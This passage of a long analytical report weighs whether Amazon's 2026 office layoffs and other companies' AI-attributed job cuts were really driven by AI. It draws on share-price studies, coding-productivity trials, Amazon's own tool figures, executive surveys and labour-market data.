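The claim about investors is the easiest of the four steps to test. The Financial Times tested it in an analysis of the previous year's AI-related layoffs, which The Irish Times reprinted in August 2026. Fewer than half of the announcements lifted the company's share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, about six weeks, companies that cited AI trailed the Nasdaq by almost 10%.

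The next-day result is less damaging than it sounds, since a share is about as likely to fall as to rise on an ordinary day. The gap of almost 10% is large, but the announcements may not have caused it. Many of the companies making these cuts sold software, and an AI-driven sell-off had hit software shares hard that year, so these companies might have trailed the index whatever reason they gave for the cuts.

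CNBC followed 23 large US companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, with an average fall of about 25%, according to the business newsletter Briefs. That average excludes the other ten companies, and if they had gained 33% on average, the whole group would have roughly broken even. The price changes also cover different periods, because Salesforce announced its cuts in September 2025 and Nike in January 2026. Nike, whose shares had fallen about 35%, had cited automation in its distribution centers, which is different from chatbots doing office work.

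In December 2025, the month before Amazon's cuts, Goldman Sachs analysts found that most of the recent increase in layoff announcements came from companies with "benign" explanations, such as restructuring driven by automation. They also found that these companies' shares fell by 2% on average, although investors used to reward such announcements, according to *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025).

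Goldman also found that the companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital expenditure, debt and interest costs than others in their industries, and slower growth in profits. Its analysts thought the real reason for the cuts might therefore be a need to save money. This is the best evidence for the first two steps of the argument, because it compares the companies' statements with their finances. But it shows only that these companies had another motive, and a company with rising debts could also have found a use for AI.

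Ma (2026), a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, reports a similar result in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*. He and his colleagues analyzed hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. When companies announced layoffs due to AI, the average stock market return was close to zero, and for more than half of the announcements it was negative or close to zero. Ma thinks these layoffs also do hidden harm. Comments about AI in employee reviews on Glassdoor became sharply more negative after companies announced such layoffs, and companies whose employees disliked AI tended to be less productive.

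Companies can still benefit for a while from talking about AI. In *AI Washing* (2025), Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, compared the "AI talk" of 721 US companies with their "AI walk" between 2016 and 2024. Li measured AI talk by how often managers used AI-related terms in their prepared remarks on earnings calls, giving more weight to the terms closest to AI. AI walk was the percentage of a company's positions that involved AI, based on employees' résumés.

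More talk about AI did not predict more AI staff, even two years later. The talk raised share prices around the earnings announcement, but AI hiring did not. Over the next 180 trading days, investors marked down the companies that had talked about AI without hiring for it. Managers whose pay depended heavily on the share price were also more likely to increase such talk without hiring. Li's results concern claims about investing in AI, not about layoffs, and the sample excludes the information and technology industries. But they show that executives can have a reason to exaggerate even when investors eventually notice.

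### Why executives might cite AI anyway

The share-price evidence weakens the claim that attributing layoffs to AI pleases investors. But the argument that companies use AI as cover depends only on executives expecting investors to be pleased, and the evidence does little to challenge that.

An executive who has already decided to cut jobs still has to choose an explanation, so the motive for crediting AI depends on how investors would have reacted to a different one. Suppose a company's shares would fall 6% if it admitted that sales were weak and 2% if it credited AI. Crediting AI would reduce the fall by four percentage points, even though investors disliked both announcements. The Financial Times compared companies with the Nasdaq, and CNBC compared them with their own earlier prices, so neither measured this difference. A proper test would compare similar companies that gave different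 reasons for similar cuts.

Executives also remember the successes that are lost in an average. Shares in Block, a payments company, jumped after it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, and Cisco's rose sharply after its own announcement. A chief executive who thinks his company is more like Block than Nike may not care much about the average.

Companies also need time to learn that a tactic has stopped working. Apart from Goldman's, the studies of AI-related layoffs came out months after the January announcements.

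By August 2026 some well-known companies had changed their message. Etsy's chief executive said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", and Microsoft's head of human resources said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had eliminated, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026). Both added that AI was changing how people work. Axios attributed this change in message mainly to worry among employees and the public. In a poll that month, 61% of US adults expected AI to reduce economic opportunities for most people. Andy Challenger, who in February thought the market was rewarding companies that mentioned AI, now warned that eagerness to replace people with software could "taint a company".

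The change was far from universal, since in July AI was the most commonly cited reason for US job cuts for the fifth month in a row. But the change still complicates the skeptics' conclusion. If companies choose their reasons to suit an audience, they will exaggerate AI's role when investors matter most and play it down when employees and customers do.

### Replies from people who think AI's role is real

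Jack Dorsey, Block's co-founder, said that "a significantly smaller team" using the company's own tools could "do more and do it better". Block was still building those tools, so his statement partly describes AI replacing workers and partly anticipates that it will. Szamet, who discussed the legal risks of AI-washing with the software-management site LeadDev, suggested that a company citing AI should be able to point to concrete changes in its organization that came from using it.

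Customer service may pass that test. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told the Financial Times that boards were ordering companies to automate "vast swathes" of customer service jobs, and gave Salesforce's 4,000 cuts as an example. Her view is consistent with Forrester's figure of nine in ten, which allows for a minority of companies with working software, but her view suggests the answer depends heavily on the kind of job.

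A former strategist at Oracle, which cut 21,000 jobs in 2026, believed that employees had been training the system that would "ultimately replace us". Oracle had attributed the cuts to increased investment in AI, which sounds more like moving money from staff to AI than replacing staff with it. Like Plumb, she knew what her employer asked her to do with AI but not necessarily how it chose whom to cut.

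Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, partly agrees with the skeptics. She doesn't find the big layoff announcements credible, but she believes AI lets employees "do a little bit more with less", so companies can get away with hiring fewer people than usual. If she is right, companies could be exaggerating AI's role in layoffs even though AI is reducing hiring, an effect that layoff figures wouldn't show.

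Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, disputed the productivity evidence. Revised figures in February 2026 lowered US job growth for 2025 to 181,000, while economic output was growing at an estimated annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. More output from almost the same number of workers means higher productivity. According to Rogelberg, Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity rose 2.7% in 2025 and attributed the rise to AI. Ma doubts this, citing evidence that remote work and downsizing are more likely causes of the productivity gains since 2021.

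That disagreement is about the whole economy, and AI could be affecting some groups of workers without changing the national figures. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, makes this point about young white-collar workers. Oxford Economics kept to its view in March 2026, but its *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) accepts that there is "plenty of evidence" of AI helping people do their jobs better. The firm therefore disagrees with Brynjolfsson mainly about whether those gains are now large enough to put many people out of work.

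### How well the argument fits Amazon

The argument fits Amazon badly. It holds that companies credit AI because admitting to overhiring is too embarrassing, but Jassy openly blamed pandemic hiring. He also played down AI's role to investors, giving up the supposed benefit of crediting it. In January, Amazon did not cite AI as a reason for the layoffs, so it had no AI claim to exaggerate.

Gimbel's version comes closer, because the excuse she imagined doesn't mention AI. In it, a chief executive tells shareholders that "the world is changing quickly" and that the company will "rightsize" and invest to win the future. Galetti's memos used similar language about a fast-changing world and Amazon's biggest bets. Such vague language can please investors without committing the company to any claim about what software can do.

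Goldman's findings also suggest that if Amazon was using anything as cover, it was the aim of reducing bureaucracy. Removing layers is the sort of benign reason that Goldman's analysts distrusted, and they suspected underlying motives of the sort Amazon may have had, such as offsetting the cost of data centers. Amazon only partly fit the financial profile of the companies announcing layoffs, because its capital expenditure was rising quickly but so were its profits.

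In October 2025, Jassy contradicted the AI explanation that his June forecast had arguably given investors. This weakens the argument that Amazon could benefit from that explanation in January without repeating it.

Skeptics should treat Amazon's denial as carefully as other companies' claims, since Amazon had its own motive to play down AI's role. In October, Amazon said that AI was changing its business but not driving the cuts, much as Etsy and Microsoft did the following August.

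Girotra's remarks apply to Amazon more directly than the rest, because they don't depend on what the company said. He wasn't convinced that Amazon had reorganized enough to need fewer people because of AI, and thought it was still scaling back from its pandemic hiring. He allowed that AI might be leading companies to cut middle managers. But he said the people who make these decisions "just need to cut costs and make it happen", and doubted that they cared about the reason. Amazon's sales growth since 2023 counts against his claim about pandemic hiring, but not his point about cost-cutting.

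## Whether AI could have done the work

AI could have replaced 16,000 office workers by helping each remaining employee get a little more done. If every employee's productivity rises by a fraction p, the company can cut p/(1 + p) of its staff and keep the same output. For example, a department of 105 people whose productivity rises 5% can do the same work with 100.

Amazon's January round cut 4.6% of its corporate workforce, so AI would have had to raise output per remaining employee by about 4.8% to replace the lost work. The two rounds together cut 8.6%, which would have required a gain of about 9.4%. These gains are modest, but they assume that Amazon wanted only the same output from its offices as before. If output has to grow by a share g while the company cuts a share c of its staff, the required gain is (1 + g)/(1 − c) − 1. Amazon's sales grew 12% in 2025, so the table includes output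 growth of 12% and 6%.

| Jobs cut | Gain needed for the same output | For 6% more output | For 12% more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 4.8% | 11% | 17% |
| 30,000 | 9.4% | 16% | 23% |

The last column is probably too high, because a company doesn't need 12% more lawyers to sell 12% more goods.

The gain also has to be an average across all office staff, most of whom don't write software. In *Lessons from Transforming Teams to AI Native Workflows* (2026), a talk by Cochran, a former member of Amazon's developer-tools group, the host said Amazon had about 100,000 developers. That would be 29% of the corporate workforce. Developers made up a little over a quarter of the October cuts in Washington State, so Amazon doesn't seem to have singled them out.

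Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, said in December 2024 that developers coded for only about an hour a day (Fortune, 2024). If AI halved that hour and changed nothing else, it would save a sixteenth of an eight-hour day. Across 100,000 developers, that would equal 6,250 jobs, well short of the 16,000 cut in January. To account for those cuts, AI would also have had to save time on developers' other tasks or in jobs outside software.

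### What studies of coding tools found

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that assign AI tools at random, so that eager users don't distort the comparison. In three such company experiments with a total of 4,867 developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Less experienced developers gained the most. But a developer can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

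*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, avoided that problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

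The slowdown may not apply to Amazon, because the sample was small, the projects were large and mature, and the tools dated from early 2025. The developers' mistake about how much time AI saved them matters more here, because executives who ask their staff the same question could be told that AI saves a lot of time when it saves none or even slows the work.

METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result ruled out zero effect. METR also considered the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR therefore thought the true speedup was probably larger.

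*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated an average time saving from AI of 6%, which would raise hourly output by 6.4%. If all of Amazon's office workers had gained that much, the company could have made the January cuts without losing output, but not both rounds of layoffs.

Larger studies inside companies show bigger gains, but it is less certain that AI caused them. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers from February to December 2025, making it the closest match to Amazon in period and type of company. It counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review. Engineers completed 40.5% more of them in weeks of heavy AI use than in their own weeks without AI, at similar levels of coding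 and browsing time.

Engineers used the assistant heavily in under a quarter of the weeks, and not at all in about a third. The gain averages roughly 23% over all weeks. Some of it may reflect engineers using AI when their work suited it. The researchers tested several other explanations. If shared deadlines explained the gain, for example, an engineer's AI use would have predicted teammates' output, but it barely did. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the tool.

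*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, but the company didn't approach its target until April 2026. The main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April's level of use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18% over the whole period, but neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

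This company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. In code projects begun before 2022, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance. Amazon has a lot of old code, so its developers' gains may have been closer to 12%.

Together, the studies make it plausible that AI had raised developers' output by 5% to 10% by the end of 2025, and perhaps by much more at some companies. That gain could have been large enough to make up for the developer jobs that were cut, but it is harder to establish whether it let a company employ fewer people.

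### From faster coding to smaller teams

Code that AI helps produce needs review, and at the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company coped by having AI review most of the code, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored took 22% longer from first change to completion. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, though their measures could have missed a slower decline.

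Other companies have seen signs of that damage. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. Repairs and reviews take time, so a team that writes code much faster may still need nearly as many engineers.

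Amazon's use of AI coding tools may have created extra work for its senior engineers. In March 2026, internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, though someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied the rule existed and said only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code, according to an earlier Fortune (2026) article. If the rule did exist, the time senior engineers spent on approvals would have offset some of the time junior engineers saved.

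Approvals cause a different kind of delay. In a conference talk, *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), Clare Liguori, a senior AWS engineer who works mostly on Kiro, gave the example of work that used to take 9 to 12 months to build and can now take one or two. A company may still spend two months deciding whether to build it and two more approving the launch. At the upper end of her figures, building time falls from 12 months to two, but the whole project only shrinks from 16 months to six. Waiting for approval doesn't keep a whole team busy, so these delays affect how soon customers get a product more than how many people Amazon needs.

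As Girotra noted, AI saves individual employees time. Even if their company captures that time, it may use it to produce more instead of cutting jobs. The company in the study by He and colleagues apparently did so. Its total pull requests tripled while pull requests per developer doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half.

Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for AI agents, told GeekWire in June 2026 that projects that once required 30 to 40 people now needed six to eight, but that his division had kept the same number of people and widened the scope of their work. His division builds the products Amazon most wants to expand, so other managers may have had less reason to keep everyone.

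### Amazon's figures for its own tools

In August 2024, Jassy wrote that Amazon's AI assistant had cut the time needed to upgrade an application to a newer version of the Java programming language from 50 developer-days to a few hours. He estimated that this had saved 4,500 developer-years, according to *Andy Jassy on using generative AI in software development at Amazon*. But an upgrade is a one-time job, and Amazon might have left many old programs alone if people had had to do the work by hand, so the estimate doesn't mean that Amazon could do without 4,500 employees.

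Its favorite example is the rebuilding of the software that runs AI models for customers of Bedrock, an AWS service. Six engineers using Kiro finished it in 76 days. The amount of work they saved depends on who tells the story:

- In December 2025 Garman said the project would otherwise have taken 30 developers 18 months, according to ThreatCluster's *AWS admits AI coding tools cause problems*.
- In an April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy said such work might normally take 40 people about a year.
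- In June, Sivasubramanian's blog post, Amazon's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, gave 30 developers and 12 to 18 months.

These baselines range from 360 to 540 person-months, compared with about 15 for the six engineers. Nobody built the system the old way, so all the baselines are guesses. According to Liguori, the 18-month estimate also included moving customers and models to the new system. The six engineers' 76 days of work may not have included that. Two of the six were distinguished engineers, and Amazon can't put engineers that senior on every team.

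A second project, at Prime Video, shows how loosely Amazon uses such numbers. Six engineers worked on a payments system for ten days with no other duties, after a senior colleague had spent three weeks preparing their tasks. They saved 556 changes to the code, compared with a baseline of 96, and cut the estimate for the whole project from 90 weeks to 24. Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don't just adopt AI tools*, a product page, lists the shorter schedule under the words "Not projections", although Liguori describes it as a revised forecast. The team attributed its gain to three factors of 1.5 each, which multiply to about 3.4, less than the nearly sixfold increase in throughput that Amazon reported. One of the three was uninterrupted time, which a manager could provide without AI.

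The most relevant evidence is a pilot in which Amazon measured how quickly about 50 ordinary teams in its stores division delivered features to customers while working through their normal backlogs. Amazon advertises a median gain of 4.5 times, but according to Liguori that was the median of the better-performing half, and the other half gained less than threefold. About three-quarters of the teams therefore fell short of the advertised figure.

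A threefold productivity gain would still be far more than Amazon needed to replace the laid-off workers, if it were real and widespread. Outsiders can't check whether it was real, because the code and delivery records are inside Amazon. It was not widespread. If the 50 teams using the new methods had ten developers each, they employed 500 of Amazon's 100,000 developers. At three times the productivity, a third of those 500 could have matched the teams' old output, freeing about 330 jobs. Liguori described extending the new methods to another 2,000 teams as a goal for 2026.

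Cochran's account also suggests that AI adoption at Amazon was far from complete. When his group first interviewed Amazon developers about AI, many weren't using it, often because they misunderstood the rules or thought they lacked permission. In 2025 he worked with only about 15 teams that were rebuilding their routines around AI agents.

Amazon has a broader measure, called "cost to serve software". AWS reported in *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience* that the cost of delivering a unit of software had fallen 15.9% in a year. If most of that cost is wages, output per developer rose by about 19%, enough to cover even the combined cuts without reducing output. But the figure covers only software, and any better tools or processes, not only AI, could have contributed. Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* says the company can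 convert such savings into engineering years. Amazon could therefore estimate how many developers AI had made unnecessary by January, but it hasn't published an estimate.

Amazon sells Kiro and has a strong incentive to advertise large gains from it, but it denied that AI was behind most of the layoffs. Large gains would be consistent with that denial if only a few teams had made them, or if Amazon used them to build more software.

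### Jobs that don't involve code

Recruiting, human resources, marketing and legal staff also lost their jobs, and there is less evidence that AI could do their work. Trials in writing and customer support found gains mainly among less experienced workers, as He and colleagues note, while other research found that people did worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Amazon's public examples are isolated. Sivasubramanian's post mentions a grocery team that now writes a design document in a few hours instead of five days, but the number of jobs this could replace depends on how often the team writes one.

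Amazon released its AI recruiter after the January layoffs, which is evidence against AI having replaced the recruiters who lost their jobs. The product, Connect Talent, schedules and conducts voice interviews without a human and launched in April 2026, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Garman expected recruiters to move on to finding and advising candidates. Amazon could have tested the software on its own applicants earlier, but McClain's explanation for the lost recruiting jobs, that Amazon was hiring fewer people, is simpler.

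Sivasubramanian told GeekWire that his team realized only in late January 2026 that AI models were good enough for a general office assistant. The team then built the desktop version of Amazon Quick, which searches a user's email, calendar and documents. Six weeks later, 200 people at Amazon were using it, and after ten weeks 10,000 were, or about 3% of the corporate workforce. Employees already had other AI tools, but Amazon was only starting to build this one when Galetti announced the January cuts.

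### Why later progress doesn't settle the question

AI improved quickly in 2026, and Amazon decided on the January layoffs when the tools were much weaker than they were by that summer. It had probably planned much of the reduction by the end of September 2025, before the November release of Claude Opus 4.5, which He and colleagues describe as a step change in coding by AI agents. In June 2026, Garman said that most of Amazon's engineers no longer wrote code line by line. In July, the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervising AI agents had moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another language in 11 days.

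This later progress makes it more believable that Amazon cut jobs in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. Jassy's June 2025 forecast looks more reasonable now that one engineer can do what used to take a team. Executives also had evidence that outsiders lacked, since the Bedrock project was finished by December 2025, in time to influence the final decisions about the January layoffs. If they expected every team to work that way within two years, they had a reason to cut jobs before the software was ready, as nine in ten of the clients Forrester described were doing. This does not prove that Amazon's managers relied on such a forecast, and they could have made the same cuts to save money.

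Later progress in AI can't show that it had already replaced anyone at the time of the layoffs. If a company dismisses its translators in January and buys good translation software in October, other employees have to translate for the nine months in between, or the company has to go without translations. Many of the Amazon employees who kept their jobs were still reporting heavier workloads in July.

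## Employer surveys and labor-market statistics

Employer surveys and national employment figures can help establish how common AI-driven job cuts were when Amazon made its own. Showing that AI caused most of Amazon's 16,000 layoffs would take much stronger evidence if AI had caused one in a thousand US layoffs in early 2026 than if it had caused one in three. The national rate alone could not settle the cause of Amazon's layoffs, because Amazon builds AI tools, was pressing its staff to use them and was spending far more on data centers than an ordinary employer.

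Layoffs are common even when the economy is healthy. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1% of their employees, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon's January layoffs, which were worldwide, equaled about 1% of that US total.

### What executives reported

The most quoted survey figure is that more than 90% of executives saw no effect of AI on employment at their firms. It comes from *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), who surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, roughly the period between Amazon's two announcements. Each executive estimated AI's effect on the firm's employment over the previous three years, choosing from five answers that ranged from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%.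 In Germany, 95% chose "no impact", compared with 89% in the United States and Britain and 81% in Australia. The average estimated effect in the United States was a 0.09% fall in employment.

An earlier version, by Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), puts the figure at "over 80%". That number seems to cover firms that saw no effect on either employment or productivity, so the two versions may not conflict.

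The sponsors make this survey more credible than most. Central banks ran the American, British and German parts, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. The US and British organizers verify the executives' identities and don't pay them. An executive also has less to gain from exaggerating AI's role to a central bank than to shareholders.

The question's wording is a bigger problem, at least for a company of Amazon's size. The 30,000 office jobs Amazon cut equal 1.9% of its workforce, including warehouse workers. Even if AI had replaced all 30,000, an Amazon executive would have had to choose the mildest negative answer, a fall of less than 5%. If AI had replaced 3,000, the effect would have been 0.2%, and "no impact" would have been a reasonable answer. Executives also had to decide for themselves whether to count jobs they had cut to pay for AI or because they expected it to improve.

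The same executives expected larger effects in the future. US firms predicted that AI would reduce their employment by 1.2% over the next three years. In Britain, where the researchers checked for differences by firm size, larger firms expected bigger reductions. British firms that expected to shrink planned to make about two-thirds of the reduction by hiring fewer people. If AI was behind all of Amazon's cuts, the company laid off a larger share of its workforce in three months than the average US executive expected to cut in three years.

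### Cuts made in anticipation

In a December 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of just over 1,000 executives, more than 600 said they had laid people off in anticipation of what AI would be able to do, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Another 29% had slowed hiring for that reason. Only 2% had made large layoffs because of what AI was already doing.

The finding that six in ten employers cut jobs because of AI is hard to reconcile with the finding that nine in ten saw no effect on employment. Some executives may have considered only work that AI had taken over when they answered Yotzov and colleagues. The Harvard survey covered global companies, which may have been larger or keener on AI than those in the central banks' samples. Surveys also disagree about much simpler questions. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of US firms used AI, while a Census Bureau survey put the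 share at 18% of businesses in December 2025.

The Harvard result is still useful because the executives distinguished expected from actual gains. Large-scale replacement was rare even among employers who readily linked their layoffs to AI. If Amazon cut jobs because of AI at all, it therefore more likely acted on expected gains than on actual ones.

Goldman Sachs surveyed its bankers about their clients, and Fortune (2025) reported the results two days after Amazon announced the October cuts. The bankers thought 11% of clients were linking layoffs to AI, and they expected technology companies to reduce headcount by 10% over three years. Amazon's two rounds cut 8.6% of its corporate workforce, which is close to the reduction the bankers expected but happened much sooner. The bankers were guessing about other companies, though they may hear about plans that executives haven't announced.

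### The New York Fed's surveys

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked businesses in its region similar questions for several years, which lets readers compare forecasts with results. In August 2025, few firms reported layoffs due to AI, according to *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. But 13% of service firms expected to make such layoffs within six months, and nearly a quarter of those planning to use AI expected to hire fewer people, Campus Technology (2025) reported.

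Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that more than 60% of service firms were using AI, up from 40% a year earlier, and about half of manufacturers were, up from 26%. TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* reports that only 4% of the service firms using AI had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months, and no manufacturers had. If service firms without AI made no such layoffs, about 2.5% of all service firms did, far below the 13% that had expected to, although the two figures cover different six-month periods. About 13% of service firms said AI had led them to hire more people.

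The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has no product to sell, and it asked firms directly about layoffs due to AI. But its surveys cover only New York and nearby areas, so the results may have little bearing on Seattle's technology companies. The surveys also count firms rather than workers laid off, so a company that dismisses two people counts the same as one that dismisses 2,000.

S&P Global found a more negative balance. The share of private-sector firms worldwide that said AI had reduced employment over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that said it had increased employment. This balance doesn't measure how many jobs were affected, and it can be negative even when most firms see no effect, so it is compatible with the executive survey.

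### Managers who admit to emphasizing AI

One survey seems to provide the admission from hiring managers that the skeptics' argument about motives lacks. Resume.org, a résumé and careers site, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025, according to People Managing People. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports that 59% said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles, according to *A survey of 1,000 hiring managers*, a forum post that quotes an article about the results.

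The 59% figure is weaker evidence of AI-washing than it appears. A manager can emphasize AI without lying if it is one of several real causes of a layoff. The survey question also combines what managers say with why they say it, so a manager who often mentions AI for other reasons has no obvious answer. Most hiring managers don't write their company's layoff announcements, and a careers site benefits from the press coverage that a surprising number attracts.

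The same survey found that 55% of companies intended to reduce headcount in 2026, but US layoffs stayed historically low that year, which gives some reason for doubt. Many of those companies may have planned tiny reductions or let people leave without replacing them. The survey makes it believable that AI-washing was common, but not that 59% of companies were doing it. Amazon's January memo would not put the company in that group, because Galetti emphasized bureaucracy in it.

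### How the Yale Budget Lab looks for AI's effects

Employment statistics don't depend on what managers are willing to admit. In an article for Brookings, the Yale Budget Lab's researchers explained that if AI were replacing people on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk of automation. If, for example, 18 of every 100 workers had highly exposed jobs before ChatGPT and 14 did three years later, the drop would be hard to miss, though it would still need an explanation.

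NewsNation reported in *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* that researchers found the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since November 2022. The researchers also found no sign that workers replaced by AI made up a growing share of the unemployed.

The lab's early 2026 update came out around the time of Amazon's cuts. According to Rogelberg, it showed that the mix of occupations was still changing too slowly to suggest a major disruption, and that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed any longer than before. She thought the report suggested there was "something to" Amazon's denial. The lack of mass replacement elsewhere does make the denial more plausible in a general way. But the lab studied the whole country, so its data would have looked the same whether or not Amazon was telling the truth.

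Figures published by SIEPR support the lab's finding. Since 2022, unemployment had risen 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. AI therefore can't explain much of the general rise in unemployment.

By August 2026 the lab had found that layoffs in the US information sector, which includes technology and media companies, had been rising since December 2025, The Irish Times reported. The rise might be relevant to Amazon, but the researchers could not link it directly to AI. They still saw little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between AI-exposed work and other work.

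The information sector's longer history makes it hard to link its job losses to AI. Human Resources Director's *The information sector has been shrinking for 3 years* reported that the sector began losing jobs in February 2023 and had lost 227,000 since that January. ChatGPT was about two months old when the losses began, so it is very unlikely that companies were cutting staff because it had taken over their work. Pandemic overhiring and higher interest rates better explain the initial decline. *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it*, also from Human Resources Director, reported that losses were continuing in August 2026 across computing, publishing and broadcasting. AI could have prolonged a slump that something else began, but the sector's monthly job totals would look much the same whether or not it had.

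### What Goldman Sachs had found by January

On 16 January 2026, twelve days before Galetti's memo, Goldman Sachs published its monthly report on AI adoption. The bank said that since December "very few employees were affected by corporate layoffs attributed to AI", according to Carrier Management. It thought AI might already be having some effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and especially technology.

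Goldman counts a layoff only if the company names AI as a reason, and Amazon did not do so in January. Even a report published in February, after the layoffs, could have left out all 16,000 jobs and reached the same conclusion.

In December 2025, Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker found no relationship between AI exposure and jobs across the whole economy, but companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others, Fortune (2025) reported. By March 2026, those companies had reduced openings by 12% over a year, compared with 8% for all companies, according to Fortune (2026). Walker described companies as newly reluctant to hire because they expected productivity gains. The difference is only four percentage points, and companies that talk about AI may also be the ones under the most pressure to save money.

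### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from payroll records. The main study is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). In the latest version available when Amazon made the January cuts, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to that of their peers in less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms.

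The update, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses data from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow the same set of firms through June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups had therefore fallen about 19% relative to the other groups, compared with 15% as of July 2025.

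Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The losses among young workers were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as a helper. This pattern makes AI a more plausible cause, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it.

Critics have proposed several other causes, and the researchers tested some of them by adjusting for differences between occupations. The estimates below compare employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

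| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0, not statistically significant |

Interest rates rose shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but they explain almost nothing here, and remote work explains a little. Other researchers, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained much more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link to AI, so the findings may differ because the data did. The results also hold without technology firms or computer occupations, which suggests that the technology industry's slump isn't the main cause.

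Education is a more serious objection, because adjusting for it halves the estimate, from about 18 points to about 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt the occupations that hire them even without AI. But language models are good at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach. If that is how AI displaces young workers, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

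Some of the trend also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. That loss erased the gain and left young workers in exposed jobs about 17 points below their position before the gain. Most of that 17-point decline came after 2022.

Finally, ADP's customers may not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in a large Census Bureau survey, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services, the industries most relevant to Amazon's offices, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, but the objections leave a substantial part of it unexplained.

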